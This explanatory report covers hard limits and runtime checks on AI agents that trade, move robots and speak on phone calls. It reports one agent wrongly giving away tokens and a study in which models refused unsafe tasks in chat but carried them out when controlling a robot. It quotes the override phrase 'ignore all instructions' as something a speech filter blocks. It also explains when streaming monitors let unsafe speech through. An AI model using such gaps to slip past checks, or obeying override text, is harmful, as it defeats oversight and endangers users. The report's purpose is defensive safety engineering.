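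The deposit is a simple and strong hard limit, because an agent that can't borrow or bet on falling prices can't lose more than the account holds. At launch, agents could place only ordinary share orders, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. Keeping the agent's account separate doesn't protect the customer's privacy, however. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says a connected agent can read the balances, transactions and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

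Robinhood gives outside agents one function that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. Customers can review an order before the agent places it, but they can also tell the agent to trade without asking. Robinhood warns that agents "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time" and makes customers responsible for watching them.

*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in September Robinhood made built-in agents available to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time. Roberts says they can opt into confirming trades, while Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* lists confirmation as on by default for the built-in agents. According to the comparison site Finder, Robinhood was still introducing approvals for outside agents some time after that launch.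 By then agents could also trade options and cryptocurrency, and customers had opened about 200,000 accounts for them.

A limit on each trade doesn't prevent a slow loss. Suppose a customer deposits $5,000 and limits each trade to $500. An agent that keeps buying and reselling the same share might lose 0.2%, or $1, each time. After 1,000 rounds it has lost $1,000, a fifth of the account, with no trade above the limit. A limit of 20 rounds a day would keep the loss to $20 a day and give the customer time to notice.

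These limits restrain the agent better than they restrain its owner. At a trading firm, risk and compliance staff must agree before a trader gets a higher limit, whereas a private customer can deposit more money during a losing streak. A broker could partly make up for this by delaying increases by a day. A stronger model is the EU rule that brokers giving clients direct electronic access to an exchange must apply their own limits, separate from the client's. ESMA says only the broker may change these limits.

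### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde mistakenly gave away its holdings of a cryptocurrency. Its creator, OpenAI employee Nik Pash, had given it a wallet containing $50,000 and the goal of turning it into $1 million. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, strangers then created a token named after the agent. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the agent held about 5% of the supply.

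Two days after the agent received the wallet, a user of the social network X asked it for 4 SOL (another cryptocurrency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent decided to send the equivalent in its own token. That was 52,439 tokens, but it sent 52,439,283, according to ChainCatcher, another news site. Pash attributed the mistake to a tool error that had forced the agent's session to restart. The agent recovered its personality from its logs but not the correct state of its wallet, and treated all its tokens as a small sum it could spend. An outside observer suggested that it might have misplaced the decimal point.

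SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* values the transfer at about $441,000, while Finance Magnates puts it at about $250,000. The recipient could sell the tokens for only about $40,000. The blockchain company Edge & Node leaves open whether the transfer was a marketing stunt, but points out that an agent with a live wallet and no hard limit on transaction size could easily make such a transfer by accident.

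The intended gift was a thousandth of the actual one, so on these valuations it was worth between $250 and $441. A limit of $1,000 per transfer would have allowed the intended gift and blocked the actual one, which was at least 250 times the limit. It would have done so whether the cause was the restart or the decimal point. But the limit would have had to operate outside the agent and read the wallet's balance directly, because the agent's record of its money was wrong.

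Lobstar Wilde's mistake was also harder to repair than an unwanted share purchase, because the agent had nothing left to sell. An agent that can both trade and make payments therefore needs a much lower limit on payments, or a list of approved recipients.

### Harm inside the limits

Hard limits are good at catching mistakes of scale, such as three extra zeros or a loop that doesn't stop, but they don't catch a bad order of normal size. If an agent acts on a false rumour and puts $10,000 into a worthless company, the order passes all five pre-trade controls.

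A limit on losses catches some bad decisions after the fact. For certain strategies in another part of its business, Knight had a limit that shut down trading automatically when losses became too large. If the hypothetical firm's agent has to stop after losing $5,000 in a day, a run of poor choices costs about that much, plus whatever the last position loses before someone can sell it. The limit works badly when prices jump, because the agent may go straight from a small loss to a large one. The agent can also lose $4,900 every day without reaching the limit, so the firm needs weekly and monthly limits.

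Tighter limits reduce the possible harm but block more good orders. They can also increase the firm's risk if they stop the agent from selling something the firm urgently needs to get rid of. A deployer can set a separate, higher limit for orders that reduce a position, provided that the software checks the position itself instead of relying on the agent's report.

Limits on individual agents also don't cap their combined effect on the market. Roberts raises the possibility that agents will buy or sell the same asset together. If each of Robinhood's 200,000 agent accounts sold $7,000 of shares at the same time, the total would be $1.4 billion, as much as Citigroup sold by mistake, and every order could be within its owner's limits. That is an extreme case, since Finder cites a total trading volume of $1.6 billion for these accounts in their first few months, an average of only $8,000 each.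 But the number of accounts is growing, and in the simulated markets described earlier, language models made similar mistakes when they received the same false information.

A deployer can't see what other people's agents are doing, but a broker can, at least for its own customers. The broker could slow orders when thousands of agents suddenly try to sell the same share. Only the exchanges and their regulators can act across brokers, mainly by halting trading.

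## Hard limits on how a robot may move

A blocked trading order never reaches the market, but a robot arm keeps moving briefly after it receives a stop command. A limit on its movement therefore has to act before the arm reaches the point it must not pass. The time available is short, since a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 16 centimetres in a tenth of a second. For this reason, the fastest limits run in the robot's controller or in a separate safety device, not in the AI model that chooses the movements.

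Factories mainly use two kinds of limit on robots that work near people. One keeps the robot far enough away to stop in time, and the other allows contact but restricts its force. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, covers both. Before its 2025 revision, most of the detail was in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the documents clause by clause. The formula for the safe distance is now in its own binding annex. The annex with the force limits is only informative, but the main text refers to it, and whoever installs the robot must now measure the forces and pressures of possible contacts.

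According to ISO (2025), the part of the standard about installed robots doesn't apply when the public or non-working adults have access. Anyone who deploys a robot in a shop or a home can use its methods but can't rely on it to cover the risks there.

### Keeping a safe distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must always be able to stop before it and an approaching person meet. The required distance is

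S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

This formula expresses the timing condition as a distance. Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and S_s is how far the robot travels while braking. C allows for how far a hand or body can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

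Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the robot takes 0.4 seconds to stop, travelling 0.2 metres as it brakes. With 0.2 metres of allowances, the required distance is

1.6 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 m.

If the robot moves at half the speed, it stops in 0.2 seconds and 0.05 metres:

1.6 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.78 m.

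Most of the 0.52 metres is saved because the person has less time to walk before the robot stops. The controller can also solve the formula for speed. With the same brakes, the robot may approach at about 0.72 m/s when the person is one metre away, and it must have stopped by the time they are 0.36 metres away.

The required distance between a person and a robot depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. Assuming 1.6 m/s would have added 18 centimetres, even though the robot needed only 0.23 seconds to react and stop.

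*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes factory cells in which a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot. The robot stops if someone enters the inner zone. When someone is in the outer zone, the robot's permitted speed rises linearly with their distance from the inner boundary, from zero there to normal speed at the outer boundary. The paper also uses tracking data on where people stand in the cell to propose better boundaries.

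### Limiting the force of a contact

A robot that shares a workbench with someone can't stay 1.3 metres away. Power and force limiting lets the robot and the person touch, provided the force and pressure of the contact stay below set limits. The standard distinguishes contact that traps a body part from contact in which the body part can recoil. Its annex gives the limits for 29 regions of the body, taken from data on pain thresholds.

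The controller needs a speed, so engineers convert the force limit into one. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the method, which treats the body part as a spring and limits the energy that the robot can transfer to it. If F is the force limit, k the stiffness of the body part, and m_r and m_h the effective masses of the robot and the body part, the maximum speed is

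v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h.

With a hypothetical limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and effective masses of 10 and 40 kilograms, μ is 8 kilograms and the robot may move at about 0.34 m/s. Reducing the arm's effective mass from 10 to 5 kilograms would raise this to 0.45 m/s. These speeds are low, and Hartmann and colleagues expect separation monitoring to remain the better choice for many faster jobs.

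The calculation also barely accounts for what the robot is holding. The same force does far more damage through the tip of a screwdriver than through a padded gripper. If a robot can pick up different tools, its deployer needs limits that change with the tool, or a list of tools the robot may not pick up near people.

### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers can enforce distance and force limits without knowing anything about the program that controls the robot. The Simplex architecture adds a second program for the robot to fall back on. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first proposed it to test new controllers and install updates on safety-critical systems. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them.

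The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s and the trusted controller can brake at 2.5 m/s². The robot needs 0.8 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch when the robot is at least one metre from the wall. At 0.7 metres, a collision is unavoidable.

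The trusted controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can recover. This region is hard to calculate for complicated machines, and if engineers can prove recovery only for part of it, the monitor has to switch to the trusted controller earlier than necessary. To avoid some of these early switches, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a system that calculates the region for current conditions while the robot is moving and can choose among several trusted controllers. It kept a mobile robot safe when the researchers injected faults and when the untrusted controller was a neural network trained by imitation.

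The arrangement suits AI because the trusted part can stay small. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that complete verification of realistic learned systems is still not feasible. Simplex restricts when the learned controller may control the robot, but doesn't make that controller verifiable. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can also return control to the learned controller once the robot is safe and stable.

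A backup is much less useful if it shares the main system's faults. If both controllers rely on the same camera software and it misses a person, the trusted controller will drive into them just as the other one would. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that running several copies of a learned component gives little protection against design errors, and extends the backup arrangement from control to perception.

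### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor replaces the untrusted controller entirely. A filter built on a control barrier function instead changes each command only as much as it needs to. Engineers define a number h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of safety. The filter allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The safety margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it can't shrink at all. If h starts out positive and the inequality always holds, the robot never leaves the safe region. Many times a second, the filter finds the permitted command closest to the one the AI model chose.

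Take an arm moving at speed v towards a fixed object at distance d, with brakes that can slow it by at most a = 2.5 m/s². A suitable choice is

h = d − v²/(2a),

which is the distance that would be left if the arm braked fully from now on. With α(h) = 2h, the acceleration u must satisfy

u ≤ a(2h/v − 1).

At 1.0 m/s, the arm needs 0.2 metres to stop, and the filter behaves as follows:

| Distance to the object | h | What the filter allows |
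|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.0 m | Acceleration of up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 0.7 m | 0.5 m | The present speed, but no acceleration |
| 0.6 m | 0.4 m | Only braking, at 0.5 m/s² or more |
| 0.2 m | 0 | Only full braking |

With α(h) = h, the arm would have to stop accelerating at 1.2 metres instead of 0.7. The definition of h matters more than the choice of α. If the engineers had defined h as the distance alone, the filter would have allowed 4 m/s at two metres from the object, but the arm needs 3.2 metres to stop from that speed.

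In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) applied the method to separation monitoring. Their filter predicts how close the robot and the person would get if the robot began to brake, accounting for whether the person is speeding up or slowing down. The standard module they compared it with assumes that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed. In simulations lasting 15,000 seconds with recorded human movements, the robot averaged 15% of its normal speed with the standard module and completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. With the barrier function, it averaged 81% and completed 789 laps.

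A gain that large would matter commercially, because a firm whose robot keeps stopping has a reason to loosen the limits. But the simulation used one set of recordings, and a cell that people rarely enter would gain less. Under another version of the filter, which let the robot dodge people freely, the robot completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the points on its route, and its detours took it into the worker's space. The better version kept the robot within a narrow tube around its planned path.

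### Robots driven by AI models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl", and produces movements, usually in short sequences. The robot begins each sequence before the model has seen what happens next. A filter can react faster than the model. In the experiments in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), the model π0.5 produced a new sequence 10 times a second, while the filter corrected the arm's speed 150 times a second.

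Some robots also have a larger reasoning model, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans the task and can call for a stop. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, this model can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. But Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that its estimate of when an event happens in a video is off by 0.96 seconds on average. This is a timing error, not a stopping delay, but a person can walk 1.5 metres in that time, which is more than the whole safe distance in the earlier example.

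Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids using the model for work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that an earlier model's ability to notice people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A deployer should use this ability in Gemini Robotics ER 2 alongside a laser scanner, not in place of one.

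### Harms that distance and force don't capture

Limits on movement work best when the danger lies in the movement itself. Other harms depend on what the objects are.

| Harm | Limit that could prevent it | What the robot must also recognise |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits someone walking past | Distance or speed | Only that something is there |
| The arm traps a hand against the table | Force | Nothing, if the limit always applies |
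| The arm knocks over a vase | Distance | That the vase is not the object to pick up |
| Water spills from a cup | Tilt and speed of rotation | That the cup is full |
| The robot hands over a knife blade first | Direction of the blade | Which end is sharp and where the person will take hold |
| The robot pours water onto a laptop | An area where it may not pour | That the object below is electronic |

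Once software has recognised a danger, a filter can often enforce a rule against it. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) restricted how fast a gripper could turn while it held a cup of water, but not while it held a dry sponge. This cut the median rotation speed for the cup by about 75%, and the robot broke none of the rules while the filter was on. But the filter can't protect against a hazard that the software never turned into a rule, and nobody can list every hazard. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) calls the common-sense constraints of working around people "innumerable".

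Sometimes the instruction itself is dangerous. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) gave seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, control of a two-armed robot and five unsafe tasks, including putting a screwdriver into a toaster, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. The paper found that the models' refusals in text did not carry over when they controlled a robot. An ordinary collision filter wouldn't prevent these tasks, because the robot can do each of them slowly, gently and without a collision. A deployer who has tested a model only in conversation therefore needs to repeat the test with the robot's controls connected, in simulation or with harmless props.

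Models also have trouble keeping to physical limits they are told about. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the ASIMOV-2.0 test, which draws on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals and a list of operating limits for robots. According to the summary of the results in *ARC* (2026), every major model broke such limits at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. Those were 2025 models, and Hansen and Xu report significant gains for Gemini Robotics ER 2 on following safety instructions. Even so, a maximum load or speed, like a trading limit, should be enforced outside the model.

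### Completed tasks can still be unsafe

Robot benchmarks usually count a task as a success if the object ends up in the right place. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety rules to two existing simulated benchmarks. A run counts as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, or the robot moves a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres or tilts a carried object by more than 15 degrees. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

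Fifteen models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. In a simulated kitchen, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one rule. Some of these violations were minor, such as moving a salt shaker by 6 millimetres, and the scenes contained no people. But a deployer can't infer safety from a high success rate, and the models ranked differently on safety than on success.

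### What a filter adds

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) placed a barrier-function filter between the π0.5 model and a simulated arm. A vision-language model picks out the obstacle most likely to be hit, and the filter keeps the gripper away from it. In 1,600 runs with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. It also raised the share of completed tasks from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked obstacles into the objects it had to pick up.

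Wilkinson and colleagues extended the protection to the whole arm and to any object it is carrying. They also tested the earlier filter again under their own rules, so the figures differ from the original ones:

| Controller | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| With the gripper filter | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
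| With the whole-arm filter | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The two filters completed about the same share of tasks safely, but the whole-arm filter had a third as many collisions. Near people, that reduction is worth the filter's lower overall completion rate. Much of the improvement came from protecting the carried object. Without that protection, only 76.7% of runs were free of collisions.

The effect on success depended on the task. In one group, where the target object varied, the whole-arm filter reduced the share of tasks completed from 49.5% to 39.0%, although the share completed without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2%. The model often kept trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. In a related problem, Hu and colleagues' filter sometimes avoided an obstacle by lifting the arm higher than it had usually been in the training data, and the model then behaved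 erratically. DAgger addresses this weakness in driving, and Hu and colleagues likewise suggest training on more of the situations a filter creates.

A collision in 8.8% of runs would be far too many around people, although the benchmark places obstacles in the robot's way by design. The robot also had unusually good information, since the simulator provided noiseless sensor data and the researchers specified which object was the obstacle for the gripper filter. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the whole-arm filter on a real robot, which moved a banana into a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. Throughout both tasks, h stayed positive. This shows the filter can run fast enough on real hardware, but two completed tasks are too few to establish a failure rate.

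### What safety training adds

Developers can also train the model to behave more safely. Fan and colleagues used their safety labels to teach π0.5 to prefer safe runs, which raised its share of safe runs on one group of tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%. Training can reduce slips, spills and rough contact that a collision filter doesn't measure, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will stay within the limits in a new situation.

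A common method penalises unsafe behaviour. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), this often leaves some violations in place or makes the robot too cautious, because the model is always trading safety against reward. *ShieldVLA* instead trains a separate network to estimate the region where recovery is still possible. The model pursues the task well inside that region and learns to recover near its edge. Across five benchmarks, a cumulative measure of safety violations fell by 57% on average, and the success rate was 0.13 higher than with SafeVLA, an earlier penalty-based method. The boundary is still a neural network's estimate, so it provides weaker assurance than a limit that engineers have proved.

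Training only on safe examples doesn't prevent all collisions either. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. On the hardest tasks that involved avoiding a simulated hand holding an object, π0.5 collided in 10.0% of runs and succeeded in 51.3%. Using a tenth as many demonstrations per task changed these rates only modestly, to 12.7% and 48.9%. A conventional motion planner with privileged information about the scene had no collisions and succeeded in 87% of runs.

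These studies measured different things, so their figures don't show whether a filter or training reduces harm more. A deployer has reason to use both, because a model that rarely chooses a dangerous movement needs fewer corrections, and the filter limits the damage when it does choose one.

### When the guarantee doesn't hold

A barrier function guarantees safety only if its assumptions are true. The most common failure is probably in perception. Hu and colleagues' proof assumes that the software has identified the obstacle correctly and that the shape drawn around it encloses it completely. Most of the remaining collisions happened because the software chose the wrong object, misjudged the obstacle's position or discarded measurements that belonged to it. Some involved parts of the arm that the filter didn't cover.

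The robot must also be allowed to touch some things. In Wilkinson and colleagues' hardware tests, an image-recognition program located the object to pick up and the place to put it, and the system removed both from the map of obstacles. If such a program mistook a hand for the target, the filter would stop protecting the hand. A deployer can reduce this risk with a separate sensor that detects people and overrides the list of targets.

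Errors in the model of movement are another cause. A carried object can slip in the gripper and stick out further than the filter accounts for, or the arm may not follow speed commands accurately. People are even harder to predict. Parma and colleagues assumed that a person's acceleration stays constant for the short time the robot needs to brake. In a test with a real person, h fell below zero when the person moved quickly towards the robot. The arm couldn't reverse immediately, so for a moment it kept moving towards them inside the minimum distance. A larger margin would help, but the robot would slow down and stop more often.

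Finally, there may be no safe command left. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes an arm between two obstacles that steers away from one and hits the other. An object can also approach faster than the arm can move away. In such cases, Parma and colleagues' controller brakes as hard as it can. When the calculation takes too long, it instead repeats the previous command. This happened in only 0.0004% of cycles, but at 500 cycles a second that is about seven times an hour. Each repeat lasts two thousandths of a second, so it is harmless unless many occur in a row. A deployer should set a limit on consecutive repeats.

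Braking is a sensible last resort for an arm in open space, but a poor one for an arm that has just pinned someone's hand to a table or a walking robot that falls over when it loses power. The deployer therefore has to choose a safe state for each situation the robot can get into, and check that the trusted controller can reach that state from there.

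## Checking speech while it is being spoken

A simple program can keep a robot arm within its speed and force limits because both can be measured. No similar measurement distinguishes true sentences from false ones, so a program that checks a phone agent's speech has to judge the words themselves. It has only the time between when the text is generated and when the caller hears it.

### Where a check can sit

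The older kind of voice agent is a chain of models. A transcriber turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The deployer can check the caller's words before they reach the language model and check the reply before it reaches the synthesiser. The second check can hold back a sentence until the sentence passes.

The chain is slow. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, a chained agent took 10.12 seconds on average to give the caller the requested answer, while five agents built on single audio models took between 4.25 and 8.40 seconds. Information can also get lost between the chain's parts, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

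A single audio model takes in sound and produces sound. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* gives that 2024 model's average response time as 320 milliseconds, about as fast as a person. These models have no text step where a check could block a sentence, so developers check a transcript that the model produces along with the sound, and cut off playback if they find a problem. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is also full-duplex, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. It decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or use a tool.

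Checking the caller's words is harder with an audio model, because the model doesn't need a transcript to start replying. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, the documentation for its Agents SDK (a toolkit for developers), warns that the transcript of the caller's latest words is a rough guide to what was said and can arrive after the reply has begun. A developer who wants to check the caller's words before the model replies has to turn off automatic replies and start each reply separately.

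LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a product that checks a caller's speech during the call. It sits between the caller's device and OpenAI's model and looks for phrases such as "ignore all instructions", which a caller might use to take control of the agent. If it finds one, the caller hears a spoken warning and the model never processes the request. However, only one of LiteLLM's filters supports live speech. If a developer selects another, the software logs an error and starts without any filter. The developer could discover this by saying a forbidden phrase on a test call.

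### The race between text and sound

The Agents SDK checks the agent's speech during a reply. By default, the check runs each time the transcript grows by 100 characters, and once more when the transcript is complete. At 15 characters a second, an ordinary speaking pace, 100 characters take nearly seven seconds to say. The caller usually hears much less than that before the first check, because the text arrives faster than the voice speaks it. This lead gives the reply a brief draft stage, and OpenAI says that it "often" allows the check to cut off unsafe output before the caller hears it.

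Whether the check is fast enough depends on a few speeds. Suppose it runs every N characters, the text arrives at g characters a second, and the voice speaks s characters a second. Let c be the time needed to reach a verdict and stop the playback, and d the time between the first text and the first sound. When the first verdict takes effect, the caller has heard

s × (N/g + c − d) characters.

The table uses hypothetical values of 15 characters a second for s, half a second for c and 0.3 seconds for d. In the "fast text" columns, text arrives at 60 characters a second, four times the speed of speech. In the "slow text" columns, it arrives at the speed of speech. The last two columns show how long the software would have to delay the sound so that the caller hears only checked speech.

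| Check runs every | Heard before the first verdict, fast text | Heard before the first verdict, slow text | Delay needed, fast text | Delay needed, slow text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 characters | 8 characters | 23 characters | 0.8 s | 1.8 s |
| 100 characters | 28 characters | 103 characters | 2.2 s | 7.2 s |
| 500 characters | 128 characters | 503 characters | 8.8 s | 33.8 s |

With fast text and the default setting, the caller hears only the first 28 characters of a long reply before they are checked. The second batch ends at character 200, and its verdict takes effect when the voice has reached only character 53, so the caller hasn't heard any of that batch. With slow text, the caller hears every batch in full before its verdict, so the check can only stop the agent from continuing.

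Short replies are harder to catch than long ones. Suppose a caller asks whether the shop will return the money, and the agent wrongly answers, "Yes, you'll get a full refund." That is 30 characters, so the check runs when the transcript is complete. Even with fast text, the caller has heard about ten characters by then, including the "Yes".

A deployer needs to measure how far the text runs ahead of the speech on real calls. The lead may be smaller with a full-duplex model than with one that takes turns, since a full-duplex model has to keep adjusting to what the caller is doing. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) says that the model supplies the text of its replies, but doesn't say how early.

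The cut-off can also fail. The Agents SDK supports two main types of connection. With one, stopping the reply also clears any sound waiting to play. With the other, WebSocket, the developer's own software has to stop the playback. If it doesn't, the caller may go on hearing a sentence that the check has already rejected.

### Checking more often, holding the sound and fixing the words

Running the check every 20 characters instead of every 100 reduces how much of a bad reply the caller hears, but a 500-character reply then needs 25 checks instead of five. The check also has to judge fragments. "You can return it" looks like a false promise until the agent adds "if it's unopened". With the setting at −1, the check waits for the whole transcript, so it has the full context, but the agent may already have spoken much of a long reply by then.

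Holding back the sound allows a reply to be checked before the caller hears it. If the text is generated quickly and checked every 100 characters, the software has to wait 2.2 seconds before it starts speaking, and the checked text then stays ahead of the speech for the rest of the reply. That wait is about seven times GPT-4o's average response time, and a caller who hears nothing for that long may start talking again. A filler sentence, like those used during a lookup, can cover most of the gap. "Let me check that for you" takes about 1.7 seconds to say, and the rest of the reply can be checked in the meantime. If the text is generated slowly, the wait before every reply would be seven seconds, which would make conversation impossible.

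For the riskiest statements, the deployer can use pre-approved wording instead of letting the model choose it. When a caller asks about a refund, for example, the model returns only a code for "eligible" or "not eligible". A program compares the code with the order record and then plays a sentence that the shop's staff approved before the call, so no one has to review the wording while it is being spoken. Fixed wording is easy to use in a chain, where the synthesiser reads whatever text it receives. With an audio model, it's safer to play a recording than to instruct the model to say the exact words.

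Fixed wording suits prices, deadlines, eligibility and medical warnings, but works badly for unexpected questions. The program can still choose the wrong sentence if the order record is wrong. The shop could sensibly use fixed sentences for commitments, a short hold for other statements about money, and the ordinary running check for the rest of the conversation.

After a cut-off, the agent has to correct itself. The Agents SDK can pass the model a note from the developer explaining what was wrong. The model also needs to know how much the caller heard, because the software may have sent audio that never played. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Joi-Bench-Task* with callers who interrupted a report of five items. GPT-Live-1 left out 3.5% of the items overall, while four other commercial agents left out between 23% and 79%. An agent with this weakness might never repeat a warning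 that the caller missed because of the cut-off.

### What streaming classifiers catch

The check can be a list of forbidden words or a classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful text. Most older classifiers check a complete reply. As *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) explains, a service that uses one must either show the reply before checking it and risk exposing the user to harm, or make every user wait for the check. Streaming classifiers check the reply as the agent produces it.

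Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, compared three such classifiers on 813 unsafe written replies. Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate model that reads the reply as it is written. SingProbe examines the internal signals of the model that is writing. Their own system, ToRA, adds a small trained component that shares most of the writing model's computation. They set each classifier to flag at most 5% of a set of safe replies, and then at most 1%. Delay is measured in tokens, the pieces of text a language model produces, which average about four characters in English.

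| Classifier | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% | Median delay at 5% | Median delay at 1% | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 61.0% | 7 tokens | 17 tokens | 86% |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 48.5% | 7 tokens | 12 tokens | 1.6% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 59.5% | 5 tokens | 8.3 tokens | 3.5% |

Seventeen tokens take about four and a half seconds to say, but in the fast-text example they arrive in about a second. A delay of that size is serious unless the text runs well ahead of the speech. Computing time is less of an obstacle. The large slowdown with Qwen3Guard-Stream came from pairing it with a writing model of the same size, and *Kelp* (2025) reports a streaming classifier that adds less than half a millisecond per token.

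Detection is the larger problem. Even at the looser setting, the best classifier missed about 15% of unsafe replies. If errors were independent, a call with 20 harmless replies would also have a 64% chance of being wrongly cut off at least once at that setting. The stricter setting lowers that chance to 18%, but the classifiers then miss between 39% and 52% of unsafe replies.

*SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences, which gives the classifier more context. It detected 90.5% of unsafe replies within the first two sentences, averaged over five benchmarks, and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe replies. Two sentences can take ten seconds to say, so this method works best when the software holds each sentence until the classifier has approved it.

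A classifier can also cut in too soon. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that in nearly 86% of cases, its classifier's first flag fell inside the sentence that human reviewers had marked as unsafe. But *NExT-Guard* (2026) found that a larger version of the same classifier, along with one other, tended to flag replies before anything unsafe had appeared, perhaps because of single words. That comparison was used to promote a rival method, and it covered 300 replies chosen because the unsafe part was easy to locate. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) aims for early action and trains its classifier to estimate how harmful the likely continuations are. It reports more timely interventions and fewer misses than a comparable classifier that waits for the violation. In a phone call, a classifier that acts early will sometimes interrupt a sentence that would have ended harmlessly.

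These tests all used written text and measured content such as violence, crime and self-harm. A polite, false statement about a refund would pass all these classifiers. To catch it, the shop needs a program that compares the amounts, dates and conditions in the transcript with the customer's order. The shop can test that program by inserting false statements into conversations from its shadow run and counting how many the program stops before playback.

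A transcript also leaves out anything that depends on the sound. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) lists a cloned celebrity voice, a scream and sexual content in a child's voice among the dangers. Their system examines the sound and the transcript separately, then combines the results. They report that it was 15% more accurate than Google's Gemini 3 used as a judge, with nearly half the delay.

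OpenAI checks both sides of GPT-Live conversations as they unfold. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says that the system can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. The card gives no detection rates or delays for these checks. Its test scores describe how safely the model itself responds, and testers tried to provoke bad behaviour with the system-level safeguards off. A deployer therefore can't tell from the card how often the checks would catch a bad sentence in time.

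### Gates on tool calls

Unlike speech, tool calls can wait for approval. In the Agents SDK, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval, and the agent's request to use it then waits while the developer's program shows the request to a person or applies a rule. The program can also approve every use of the same function for the rest of the session. This would be unwise for refunds, because once a harmless refund was approved, a harmful one would be approved automatically.

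A voice agent that cannot make the payment itself is safer still. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the agent can only forward a refund request and the conversation so far to a separate agent on the company's server. GPT-Live-1 makes this split easier because it can leave reasoning and tool calls to a second model, such as GPT-6 Astra. The gate can sit with the second model while the first keeps talking to the caller.

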